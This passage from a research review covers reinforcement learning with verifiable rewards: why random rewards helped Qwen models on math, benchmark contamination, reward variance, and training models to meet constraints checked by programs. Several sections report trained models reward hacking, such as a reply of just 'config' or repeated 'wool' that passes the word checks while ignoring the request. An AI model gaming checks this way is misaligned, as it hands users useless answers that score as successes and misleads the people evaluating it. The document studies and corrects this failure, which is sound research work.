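Clipping can only take effect when the model makes several updates from one batch of answers, because $\rho$ equals 1 at the first update. Shao and colleagues could therefore remove it by switching it off in the code or by changing either of two batch sizes so that each batch produced a single update. In the runs they show, of up to 650 steps, neither the share of code nor the score rose reliably without clipping. Runs repeated with other random seeds gave erratic results, and some improved by chance.

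Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same clip range, learning rate and training problems, and found nearly the opposite. Their unclipped runs often improved, while clipped ones could get worse. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average in their runs, and never more than 0.2%. From this they calculated that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes, and concluded that the correction is too small to matter.

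That calculation is a weaker objection than the unclipped runs because it compares the typical sizes of the two terms and ignores their directions. With random rewards, the larger term points in a different direction each time and tends to cancel out, while a small bias in a constant direction adds up over hundreds of steps. Both teams saw improvement in some of the unclipped runs, and they disagree mainly about whether it was luck.

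Chen and colleagues also tracked the models' entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers. Under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping, as the clipping account predicts, and rose without it. But scores could improve in either case, so greater confidence alone does not explain a better score. When they replaced the training problems with harder ones from past AIME competitions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fluctuated without improving, while QwQ-32B and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved when trained on the same problems.

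Their explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. In a group of $G$ answers of which $n$ are right, an accurate reward would give the right answers a total advantage of $n(G-n)/G$, before division by the standard deviation. Replacing that reward with a coin toss loses the same amount on average. With 16 answers, the expected loss is 4 if half are right and 1.75 if 14 are right, so a strong model loses less and its score should fluctuate less. But because the expected loss equals the whole advantage, random rewards give the right answers no advantage on average, however strong the model is. The argument explains why strong models have steadier training curves but not why their scores go up.

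### Memorised test questions

Qwen's developers pretrained it on a very large collection of web pages, which may have included the test problems and their solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* checks for this by asking a model to complete a question from its first part. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed a MATH-500 question about powers of 2 word for word and then answered it correctly. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question from the same words.

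Given the first 60% of each question, the models reproduced the rest exactly this often:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, the figures were 2% and 1%. It is hard to see how a model could solve half the MATH-500 problems without their endings unless the problems had been in its training data. The two AIME rows also match the training results, in which the coin-toss reward raised scores by ten points on the 2024 competition and by little or nothing on the 2025 one.

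To see what rewards do when there is nothing to remember, the same team generated arithmetic problems at random. Each combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in up to 20 steps. For training, the team used sets of 1,000 problems with five or ten steps each, keeping 300 from each set for testing. The answers often run to many decimal places, and a model would almost never have earned a pass-or-fail reward. The team therefore used a score between 0 and 1 that falls as the model's answer $a$ moves away from the correct answer $b$:

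$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right)$$

With the correct reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually scored higher in one attempt than the untrained model had in its best of 16. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers ruined the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct never beat its own best of 16, even with the correct reward, so Qwen does seem to be better at math than Llama, in addition to having had the test in its training data.

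*Reasoning or Memorization?* concludes that the gains on MATH-500 come from memorisation rather than code reasoning. It accepts the clipping argument and applies it to memorised answers, whose tokens tend to have very high probabilities. A typical token in the ten-step arithmetic problems has a probability of about 0.5, so clipping gives it no particular help.

However, the arithmetic test does not settle whether memory or code reasoning explains the gains, because neither is much help on it. Writing a program without running it is of little use for a ten-step calculation with long decimals, so a coin-toss reward that only strengthened code reasoning would fail there too. Comparing models does not separate the two explanations either, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B has both the best memory of the benchmark questions and the most useful coding habit. Shao and colleagues report that it stays accurate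 on familiar problems when the numbers change, which suggests that it has learnt more than the answers. But when they retold a problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. It may remember types of problem and how to solve them, as well as particular questions.

The distilled Llama model's improvement does not rule out memorisation either. Chen and colleagues present it as evidence that contaminated test data cannot be the whole cause, but they also say that both its starting model and the model it was distilled from show signs of contamination on MATH-500. Their better evidence is that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained little from random rewards, even though it may also have been trained on the test questions.

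### Starting scores that were too low

A model can also appear to improve because its score before training was measured with an unsuitable prompt. Qwen's developers trained their instruction-tuned models to use a fixed chat format, with markers around the request and the answer, but the base models never learnt it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* tested both kinds of model with and without this format. The base models scored far lower with it, while the instruction-tuned models' scores hardly changed. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from training only brings it back to the score it could already reach with a plain prompt.

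The audit by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most of the seven papers it covered reported starting scores that were too low. Three of the seven propose rewards based on a model's own confidence, so doubts about the starting score extend beyond the coin-toss reward. Where a trained model does no better than a properly measured untrained one, a developer could get the same result by fixing the prompt and sampling settings, without any training. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual test answers so that others can check the results.

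This explanation fits base models better than instruction-tuned ones, which already produce the expected format and so have less to gain from learning it. Even for base models, it cannot explain why some rewards did better than others when training started from the same model.

### Accurate rewards that barely separate a model's answers

A coin toss is an extreme case. Most rewards are right more often than not, and models differ in how well they learn from those as well. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They explain that if a verifier passes a share $e_+$ of wrong answers and fails a share $e_-$ of right ones, random errors multiply the useful signal by

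$$J = 1 - e_+ - e_-$$

Rewards assigned by coin toss have $e_+ = e_- = 0.5$, so $J = 0$ and the model should learn nothing. Reversing 30% of the rewards gives $J = 0.4$, which should only slow learning. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, not far below the 75.9 it reached with accurate rewards, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. The formula has no term for the model, so it cannot explain this difference.

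Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied a quantity that depends on both the reward and the model. For a given prompt, the reward variance is

$$\text{Var}(r) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two answers that the model writes independently. It is large when the reward gives clearly different scores to answers the model is likely to write. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs that the reward puts in the right order, and it takes no account of the distance between them. Suppose half of a model's answers are good. A reward that scores good answers 0.51 and bad ones 0.49 is as accurate as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, but its variance is 0.0001 instead of 0.16.

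Razin and colleagues prove that the time a model needs to improve by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $\text{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$, where $\text{Var}(r)$ is the variance of the reward, averaged over the training prompts. In the example the variance is 1,600 times smaller, so the minimum time is about 12 times longer, other things being equal. When likely answers have nearly equal scores, a small change to the model hardly changes its average reward. Training then follows an almost flat slope, and the proof shows that the slope cannot steepen quickly.

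A developer could fix this example by multiplying every score by 40, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation. But no rescaling helps when the model rarely writes the answers the reward favours. Suppose a reward gives 1 for a certain kind of solution and 0 otherwise, and one model writes that kind half the time and another 1% of the time. The variance of the reward is 0.25 for the first model and 0.0099 for the second. In groups of eight, the second model will produce no rewarded answer 92% of the time, so all eight scores will be 0 and GRPO will have no differences to rescale.

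Razin and colleagues use this idea to prove that the best reward depends on the model. Suppose a prompt has two good answers, and one reward favors only the first while another favors only the second. A model that often writes the first answer and almost never the second will learn quickly from the first reward and arbitrarily slowly from the second, and a model with the opposite habits will do the reverse. In the proof, both kinds of model start with the same average quality, so the difference in learning speed doesn't come from one being stronger. The proof assumes exact updates and a simplified model with a separate parameter for every possible answer.

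They also tested the idea on real models, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgment. They instruction-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a base model, and then trained it on several other rewards. After one pass through the data, the gain in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, including a copy of ArmoRM that the team had altered to reduce its variance. The copy ranked every pair correctly but had the lowest variance, and training on it led to much slower improvement than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes, some of those less accurate rewards raised ArmoRM's score more than training on ArmoRM did, though with longer training the gains can level off early or the model can start reward hacking.

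In another experiment, the team trained Pythia and Llama-3.2 models of various sizes using four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from one trained model to another. The reward model with the highest variance was also inaccurate. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in ArmoRM's score.

Reward variance therefore helps to explain why an accurate reward works faster on some models than on others. A correct-answer reward will probably vary less on OLMo2-7B, which solves 9% of MATH-500, than on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solves about half. But variance cannot explain why the coin-toss reward affects models differently, because its variance is 0.25 for every model. It also doesn't explain Llama's collapse under reversed rewards, since the theorem predicts only slow learning.

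### What to expect from an untested family

If a model's existing habits matter most, a few hundred answers from an untested instruction-tuned model should be enough to predict how a reward will affect it. If one style is clearly more accurate but the model doesn't always use it, even a poor reward may raise the score by making that style more common. If the model's most common style is less accurate, as in OLMo2-7B-SFT, the reward has to discourage it. If no style is clearly more accurate, only an informative reward should help.

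The clipping account predicts that random rewards will make the model do more of what it already does, whether good or bad, and that the effect will disappear when each batch produces a single update. The two teams that have tested the single-update prediction on Qwen report conflicting results, so it is the least certain of the predictions.

If the gains come from memorised questions, a spurious reward will help only on tests that existed before the model's pretraining ended and whose truncated questions the model can complete. If the gains come from an understated starting score, they will shrink when the developer gives the untrained model its best prompt before comparing it with the trained one. Both checks take little compute because neither requires a training run.

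Reward variance helps predict how quickly a given reward will improve a given model. To measure it, the developer can sample several answers to each training prompt, score them, and see how far apart the scores are. If nearly all the answers get the same score, the reward will probably be slow to improve this model, even if it worked well on Qwen. Random scores can also vary widely, so the developer also needs to check that better answers get higher scores.

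## Instruction constraints checked by a program

RLVR can also train a model to meet constraints in a request, such as a word limit. Pyatkin and colleagues trained instruction-tuned models from three families this way, and all three became much better at meeting constraints, including kinds that were absent from training. But a program that counts words doesn't check whether the response answers the request, and after this training the models often answer requests less well.

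### From constraints to a reward

Pyatkin and colleagues took requests from Tülu 3's instruction-tuning data and attached between one and six constraints to each. They picked the constraints at random but kept a list of those that contradict each other, and never combined them. Most runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. Each constraint has its own Python check, which returns 1 or 0. For a prompt with $n$ constraints, the reward is

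$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,m_i\,v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the result of check $i$, and the weight $w_i$ and multiplier $m_i$ allow a developer to make some constraints count for more. If these are all 1, the reward is the number of constraints the answer meets.

Suppose a user asks for a packing list for a week in Norway, in two paragraphs and at most 150 words, with the word "wool" exactly three times, and the reward is one point for each constraint met. A helpful list that uses "wool" only twice but meets the other two constraints scores 2. An answer that consists of "Wool wool." and, in a second paragraph, "Wool." scores 3.

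Rewarding each constraint met gives partial credit, which is useful because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal rewards. If a model meets each of six constraints half the time, independently, it meets all six in one of 64 attempts on average. A reward for meeting all six would be zero for every answer in 78% of groups of 16, whereas the number of constraints met would vary within almost every group. An all-or-nothing reward can still work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward that is 1 only if an answer passes every check, some done by programs and some by AI judges, and reports a gain of 24.7% on IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints.

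### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

The most popular test of whether models follow constraints that a program can check is IFEval, which has about 540 prompts and 25 kinds of constraint, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). By 2025 some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. But developers often generate training data from the same 25 kinds of constraint, so a high score may only mean that a model was trained on them.

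Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to find out. It has 300 prompts and 58 other kinds of constraint, such as using two statements for every question, or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The requests come from real chatbot conversations, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. When the benchmark came out in 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

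The team trained models on the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval and 29 more that it wrote. IFEval therefore measures how well a model has learnt constraints it trained on, and IFBench measures how well that skill carries over to other constraints. However, one constraint, which requires a given word at a given position in a given sentence, is in both the training list and IFBench, and a few others in the two lists are very similar.

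### Gains in three model families

| Instruction-tuned starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

With 300 prompts, an IFBench score near 45 has a standard error of about three points, so chance can't explain gains of 15 to 28 points. In the mathematics experiments, OLMo models improved clearly only when the reward was for correct answers. On IFBench, OLMo gained the most, and the three models finished with nearly equal scores. This is good evidence that the reward works across families, at least at this size. However, Pyatkin and colleagues compared each model only with its own starting point, not with a control reward.

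Tülu improved most on constraints about individual words, where its score rose from 7.0 to 48.1. Its score on counting rose only from 45.3 to 53.1.

The skill also carried over better when training prompts had up to five or six constraints rather than up to three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one whose training covered the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked as well as training on exactly that range, and often better.

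Base models scored even higher on IFBench after training: 54.1 for Llama 3.1, 53.7 for Qwen2.5 and 46.6 for OLMo 2. Pyatkin and colleagues had the base models write out their reasoning before answering, with a limit of 10,240 tokens. This may account for the difference, so the scores don't show that instruction tuning hinders the training. The Qwen base model also scored only 1.1 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 after training, so it was no substitute for an instruction-tuned model.

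Scores have risen considerably since. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report 83.1% on IFBench after training an NVIDIA model on program checks alone. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token, and reasons before it answers. The team discarded groups in which all 16 answers passed or all failed. They also gave no reward to answers that reached the length limit, because long training had made the model write far more than the constraints required. They made one update per batch, so the score could not have been affected by clipping, which may explain why random rewards helped Qwen on mathematics.

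### The same checks as DPO pairs

Pyatkin and colleagues used the same checks to build pairs for DPO. They sampled answers from five models and, for 31,751 prompts, paired an answer that met every constraint with an answer that violated at least one. They then trained Tülu 3 on the same prompts with DPO or GRPO.

| Starting model | Training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | none | 72.8 | 20.7 |
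| | DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| | GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | none | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| | DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| | GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO leads by nine or ten points on IFEval. On IFBench it leads by 3.4 points from one starting model and 1.3 from the other, which could be chance. GRPO's score of 30.6 is 14 points below that of the main run from the same model, so training prompts and settings can matter more than the algorithm on unfamiliar constraints.

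DPO's problem may have been a shortage of good pairs. The best of the five models met every constraint in only 26% of its answers, and the weakest in 6%. Of the prompts where the models met every constraint, 54% had a single constraint and 2% had five, so the pairs mostly covered easy cases. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, had the same shortage with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They sampled 64 answers to each instruction, but only 20% of the instructions yielded a usable pair. DPO lowered the IFEval score by about a point, to 71.5, while their version of GRPO raised it to 83.7.

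### What happens to the answers

The training that raised Tülu's IFBench score lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate answers against the request with the constraints removed, and the trained model's answers scored lower than the original model's. In one case, the task was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit. The constraints required at least 972 words, five uses of "interview", four other keywords and six highlighted sections. The model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and did not address the flower shop problem.

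Yoon, Seo and colleagues measured this trade more systematically in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). They applied IF-RLVR to Tülu 3 8B DPO and to Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, training each Qwen3 model once with written-out reasoning and once without. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, but average response quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Quality fell in all five configurations.

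One request was to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times. Before training, the model gave a short, usable explanation that met the constraint, and the judge gave it 7. After training, the model answered only "config", which also met the constraint, and the judge gave it 1.

Some of the measured loss in quality might be unavoidable. IFBench includes constraints that require the model to repeat the request instead of answering it, or to pick an option without explanation. An answer that fully complies will look poor to a judge who sees only the request. But Yoon and colleagues found that quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training, even though the original model had met the same constraints with better answers. Quality fell by 2.05 points on prompts that the model passed only after training.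 The biggest losses came with constraints on individual words, where the answers also became much shorter.

Released models show the same pattern. The OLMo 3 family includes three pairs of checkpoints, one after DPO and the next after RLVR, and in each pair the RLVR checkpoint meets more constraints but gives worse answers. Constraint checks were only one part of OLMo 3's reinforcement learning, so these pairs don't isolate the cause as the five controlled runs do. Among the frontier models Yoon and colleagues tested, those with higher constraint scores tended to have lower response quality. When DeepSeek V4 Pro was asked a question with the added condition that the answer contain exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". Three AI judges gave this reply an average of 2.00, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer without the condition. IFBench counts the reply as a success, and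 Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation site, rates instruction following by IFBench's constraint scores alone.

Conversely, training on preferences can make models worse at following strict constraints. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), models with 8 and 14 billion parameters improved on nearly every benchmark after training with a preference reward model, but got worse on IFEval. NVIDIA attributes this partly to people liking qualities in an answer that can conflict with a strict constraint.

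### Adding a preference reward model

The obvious remedy is to reward both things at once. Pyatkin and colleagues combined the sum of the checks, $V$, with the score $S$ that a preference reward model gave the answer:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7\\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7\\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. An answer that meets no constraint gets no bonus, however good it is. For a prompt with two constraints, a good answer that meets one gets a reward of 2 and a poor answer that meets both gets 1.5, so quality can outweigh meeting a second constraint.

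Training Tülu 3 8B DPO with this reward gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 31.6, almost back to the 33.5 it scored before this training. IFEval reached 86.1, but IFBench reached only 30, about 15 points less than with the checks alone. Part of that shortfall may come from the smaller run, which used 1,100 steps and 8 answers per prompt instead of the usual 2,000 or so steps and 16 answers. This remedy also requires preference data, which the verifier was meant to make unnecessary.

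### What the verifier leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out what is missing from the verifier's reward. Write $x$ for the request, $c$ for its constraints and $y$ for an answer. A model that handles both should prefer answers with a high $p(y\mid x,c)$, and

$$p(y\mid x,c) = \frac{p(c\mid x,y)\;p(y\mid x)}{p(c\mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every answer, so the best answer is the one that maximises

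$$\log p(c\mid x,y) + \log p(y\mid x)$$

The programs check whether the answer meets the constraints, which corresponds to $p(c\mid x,y)$. The verifier's reward does not include $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of the answer given the same request without constraints. In the Python example, the short explanation and the word "config" both meet the constraint, so only $p(y\mid x)$ distinguishes them.

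To estimate it, Yoon and colleagues use the model as it was before training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and average over the answer's tokens:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$$

IF-RLVR lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91 on Qwen3-1.7B. The typical token's probability fell from 22% to 0.3%, so the trained model was producing text that the original would hardly ever have produced in reply to the request alone.

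The likelihood $p(y\mid x)$ measures how typical an answer is of the original model, and Bayes' rule doesn't show that it measures quality. It is a fair stand-in for quality only if the original model answers well, and even then some bad text is very predictable. When Yoon and colleagues simply added the likelihood to the reward, the model learnt to repeat itself. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens on average, and quality fell to 1.91, lower than with no likelihood term.

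### CALIF

Their remedy, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards answers whose likelihood lies within a range. Before training, the original model writes one answer to the request with its constraints and one to the request without them. The average log-likelihoods of these two answers, both computed for the request alone, give a lower limit $\ell_0$ and an upper limit $\ell_1$. With $r_{\text{ver}}$ as the share of constraints that an answer meets, the reward for an answer that meets at least one is

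$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{ver}} & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0\\ r_{\text{ver}} + \alpha & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1\\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.9, the prompt has two constraints, and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the value in the main experiments.

| Average log-likelihood of the answer | Reward if it meets both constraints | Reward if it meets one |
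|---|---|---|
| −5.0 (curt or off the subject) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| −1.2 (within the range) | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| −0.5 (suspiciously predictable) | 0 | 0 |

Unlike the preference bonus, this bonus is too small to outweigh a constraint, so it mainly decides between answers that meet the same number of constraints. When all the answers in a group pass every check, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes a tiny bonus count as much as a large one. This probably explains why quality held up on Qwen3-1.7B for every $\alpha$ that Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1.

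They also tested CALIF's parts separately on Qwen3-1.7B without written-out reasoning.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |

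Without the lower limit, nearly every answer that passes a check gets the bonus, and the result is the same as with IF-RLVR. Removing the upper limit makes answers longer and somewhat worse. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model can't replace the two limits, because raising the penalty until quality was back at 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00, less than a point above its starting value.

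Across the five configurations, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64 and response quality slightly, from 4.51 to 4.59. It achieved a gain in constraint satisfaction about 43% as large as IF-RLVR's, without IF-RLVR's loss in quality. On Tülu 3 8B DPO, it reached 29.78 on IFBench, almost the same as the 30 that Pyatkin and colleagues got from that model with a preference reward model. CALIF needs no preference data beyond what went into the original model. The comparison is rough because the two teams scored quality differently and may also have scored the constraints differently.

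Yoon and colleagues then used three benchmarks on which an AI judge grades answers against a list of criteria, giving nine scores for each configuration. CALIF beat the original model in 40 of the 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR beat it in 14. Several of the scores come from the same answers, so CALIF's 40 wins are weaker evidence than 40 independent wins would be. Three of CALIF's five losses were on usefulness and factual accuracy, all by less than a point.

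IF-RLVR's 14 wins are unevenly spread. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 won six of its nine comparisons when it reasoned before answering, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version won none when it answered without reasoning. Stronger models may be better able to meet a constraint while still fulfilling the request, but two sizes from one family are too little evidence to tell.

### Asking a judge what the program can't check

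Other developers have added an AI judge to the programs. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses code to check length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to check constraints such as style. The code gives 1 if the answer meets all the constraints it can check, the judge does the same for the rest, and the reward is the average of the two scores. A test on pairs of answers that differed in whether they met a constraint supports this split. For constraints a program can check, code picked the right answer 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B alone 31.5%. For the others, the judge picked the right answer 48.1% of the time and code 13.2%.

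Training with code checks and QwQ-32B as a judge raised Tülu 3 SFT from 68.4 to 84.5 on IFEval, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 from 59.9 to 75.6. With code checks alone, Tülu reached only 74.7, but about 78% of the constraints in the training data needed a judge, so this is weak evidence of how code checks perform on data designed for them. With Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, which is larger than QwQ-32B but doesn't reason at length, Tülu reached 76.9.

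Peng and colleagues report that VerIF did not harm general ability, and Tülu's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0. In IF-RLVR the score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, so the two runs ended with similar scores. VerIF started from a Tülu model without preference training, which already scored low on chat quality. The finished Tülu 3, which has had that training, scores 39.9 in the same evaluation. The distilled Qwen model's score fell slightly under VerIF, from 16.6 to 15.5. VerIF's prompts may also have helped, because Peng and colleagues derived most of the constraints from existing answers to each request. A good answer that met those constraints therefore already existed, which isn't guaranteed when constraints are picked at random.

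VerIF's judge still checks only constraints. In IFDecorator, Guo and colleagues also use a judge, usually Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to check whether the answer does what the user wanted. They give a reward of 1 only if the answer passes this intent check and all the constraint checks. To keep this strict reward from being zero most of the time, they adjust each instruction until a model passes it sometimes but not always. This left them with just 3,625 training prompts.

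Reward hacking was measured with separate trap prompts that never affected the reward. One type asks for a title in double angle brackets and catches models that return the placeholder "title" instead of writing one. The intent check cut the share of traps that caught the model from 14.53% to 7.60%. With program checks alone, the share reached 65.74% at its worst, and a penalty for drifting from the original model didn't prevent high rates. A run without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 83.7% for the complete method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the higher score came with more reward hacking.

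| Remedy | What it adds to the program checks | Models tested | Constraint score, before and after | Quality, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward | preference reward model | Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFBench 25.5 → 30 | AlpacaEval 2: 33.5 → 31.6 |
| CALIF | likelihood under the original model | Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFBench 27.0 → 34.6 on average | AI judge: 4.51 → 4.59 on average |
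| VerIF | AI judge for constraints code can't check | Tülu 3 SFT | IFEval 68.4 → 84.5 | AlpacaEval 2: 7.9 → 22.0 |
| | | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | IFEval 59.9 → 75.6 | AlpacaEval 2: 16.6 → 15.5 |
| IFDecorator | AI judge for constraints and intent | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval 72.6 → 83.7 | MT-Bench: 8.39 → 8.42 |
| | | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | IFEval 79.5 → 87.4 | MT-Bench: 8.46 → 8.57 |
| | | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval 73.9 → 80.2 | MT-Bench: 8.12 → 8.30 |
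| | | Qwen3-8B | IFEval 83.2 → 85.4 | MT-Bench: 8.73 → 8.79 |

The IFEval gains in the table look larger than the IFBench gains partly because IFEval's constraints are easier and more familiar. IFDecorator covers the widest range of models and improved all four. Llama gained 6.3 points and Qwen2.5-7B gained 11.1, although their starting scores were almost the same. IFDecorator used a larger Qwen2.5 model both to set the difficulty of the prompts and to judge the answers, which may have favoured the Qwen models.

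Only Yoon and colleagues compared their remedy, CALIF, with an AI judge under the same conditions. They replaced its likelihood test with a quality score from Qwen3-30B-A3B. On Tülu 3 8B DPO, the judge led to slightly higher answer quality (5.43 against 5.23) but lower constraint satisfaction (26.89 against 29.78). The pattern was the same on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 with reasoning. The judge had an advantage on quality because it used the same instructions as the final evaluation. Using the judge also requires running a second, much larger model throughout training, while CALIF needs at most one extra pass of the original model over each answer.

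Yang and colleagues use the rewards one after the other instead of combining them. They train on program checks first, accepting that this can lower the model's score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, and recover the loss in later stages, which include training with a preference reward model. This order works because the later training hardly affects constraint scores, as long as the model reasons before answering throughout. When they also ran the preference stage without reasoning, the model lost more instruction-following ability than they could recover. The finished model scores 82.9 on IFBench and 83.5 on ArenaHard, the best results among these methods for both constraint following and chat quality. But its preference stage relies on tens of thousands of human comparisons, so program checks supplement preference data here rather than replace it.

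## Checklists and rubrics graded by an AI judge

Length limits and required words cover only a small part of what people ask for. A developer can have a language model list the requirements of a particular request, such as one for a translation or medical advice, and grade each answer against the list. Training on these grades improved a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on five instruction-following benchmarks, while training on scores from reward models improved it on some and made it worse on others. In medicine and science, however, similar training led to long answers that met more criteria but that AI judges rated worse when they did not see the criteria.

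### Writing a checklist from flawed answers

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). Each checklist is a set of yes/no questions about an answer, which is acceptable only if every question gets a yes.

The simplest way to get a checklist is to show a language model the request and ask for one, but the result may just repeat the request in pieces. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore had four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, answer each request first. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct then read these answers, which varied a lot in quality, and listed the ways an answer could fail. It also gave each checklist item a weight from 0 to 100.

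The team compared the two kinds of checklist by hand on 50 requests, and preferred the ones based on sample answers 56% of the time and the direct ones 38% of the time. The largest difference was in whether each item covered a single point, where the checklists based on sample answers scored 90 and the direct ones 68. GPT-4o compared the checklists on 500 requests and also preferred those based on sample answers. However, it rated them slightly less comprehensive than the direct ones, while the team had rated them more comprehensive.

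In early runs, the model sometimes learnt to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer. To prevent this, Viswanathan and colleagues added an item to every checklist, with the full weight of 100, that requires the answer to address the request directly, leave out irrelevant material and use a tone that suits the context. They then built checklists for 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

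### Grading two translations

The model in training writes two answers to each request. For each checklist item $k$, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct gives each answer 25 scores between 0 and 100, and their average is $s_k$. If code can check the item exactly, a program also gives a score $v_k$ of either 0 or 100. With $w_k$ as the item's weight, the answer's total score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad c_k = \begin{cases} (s_k+v_k)/2 & \text{if there is a program}\\ s_k & \text{if there is not}\end{cases}$$

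One request in the paper is to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish. Its checklist covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is an accurate and complete translation, each with a weight of 100. One answer is a correct translation, and the other is a jumble of Spanish, Chinese and fragments of English.

| Grader | Correct translation | Jumble |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct without the checklist | 100 | 100 |
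| Program | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with the checklist | 95.2 | 0 |

The program presumably passes the jumble because it checks only for Spanish characters. If the program applies only to the language item, the jumble scores 50 on that item and 0 on the other, for a total of 25, while the correct translation scores about 96. Without the checklist, the same judge rates the two responses equally, so the pair would provide no training signal.

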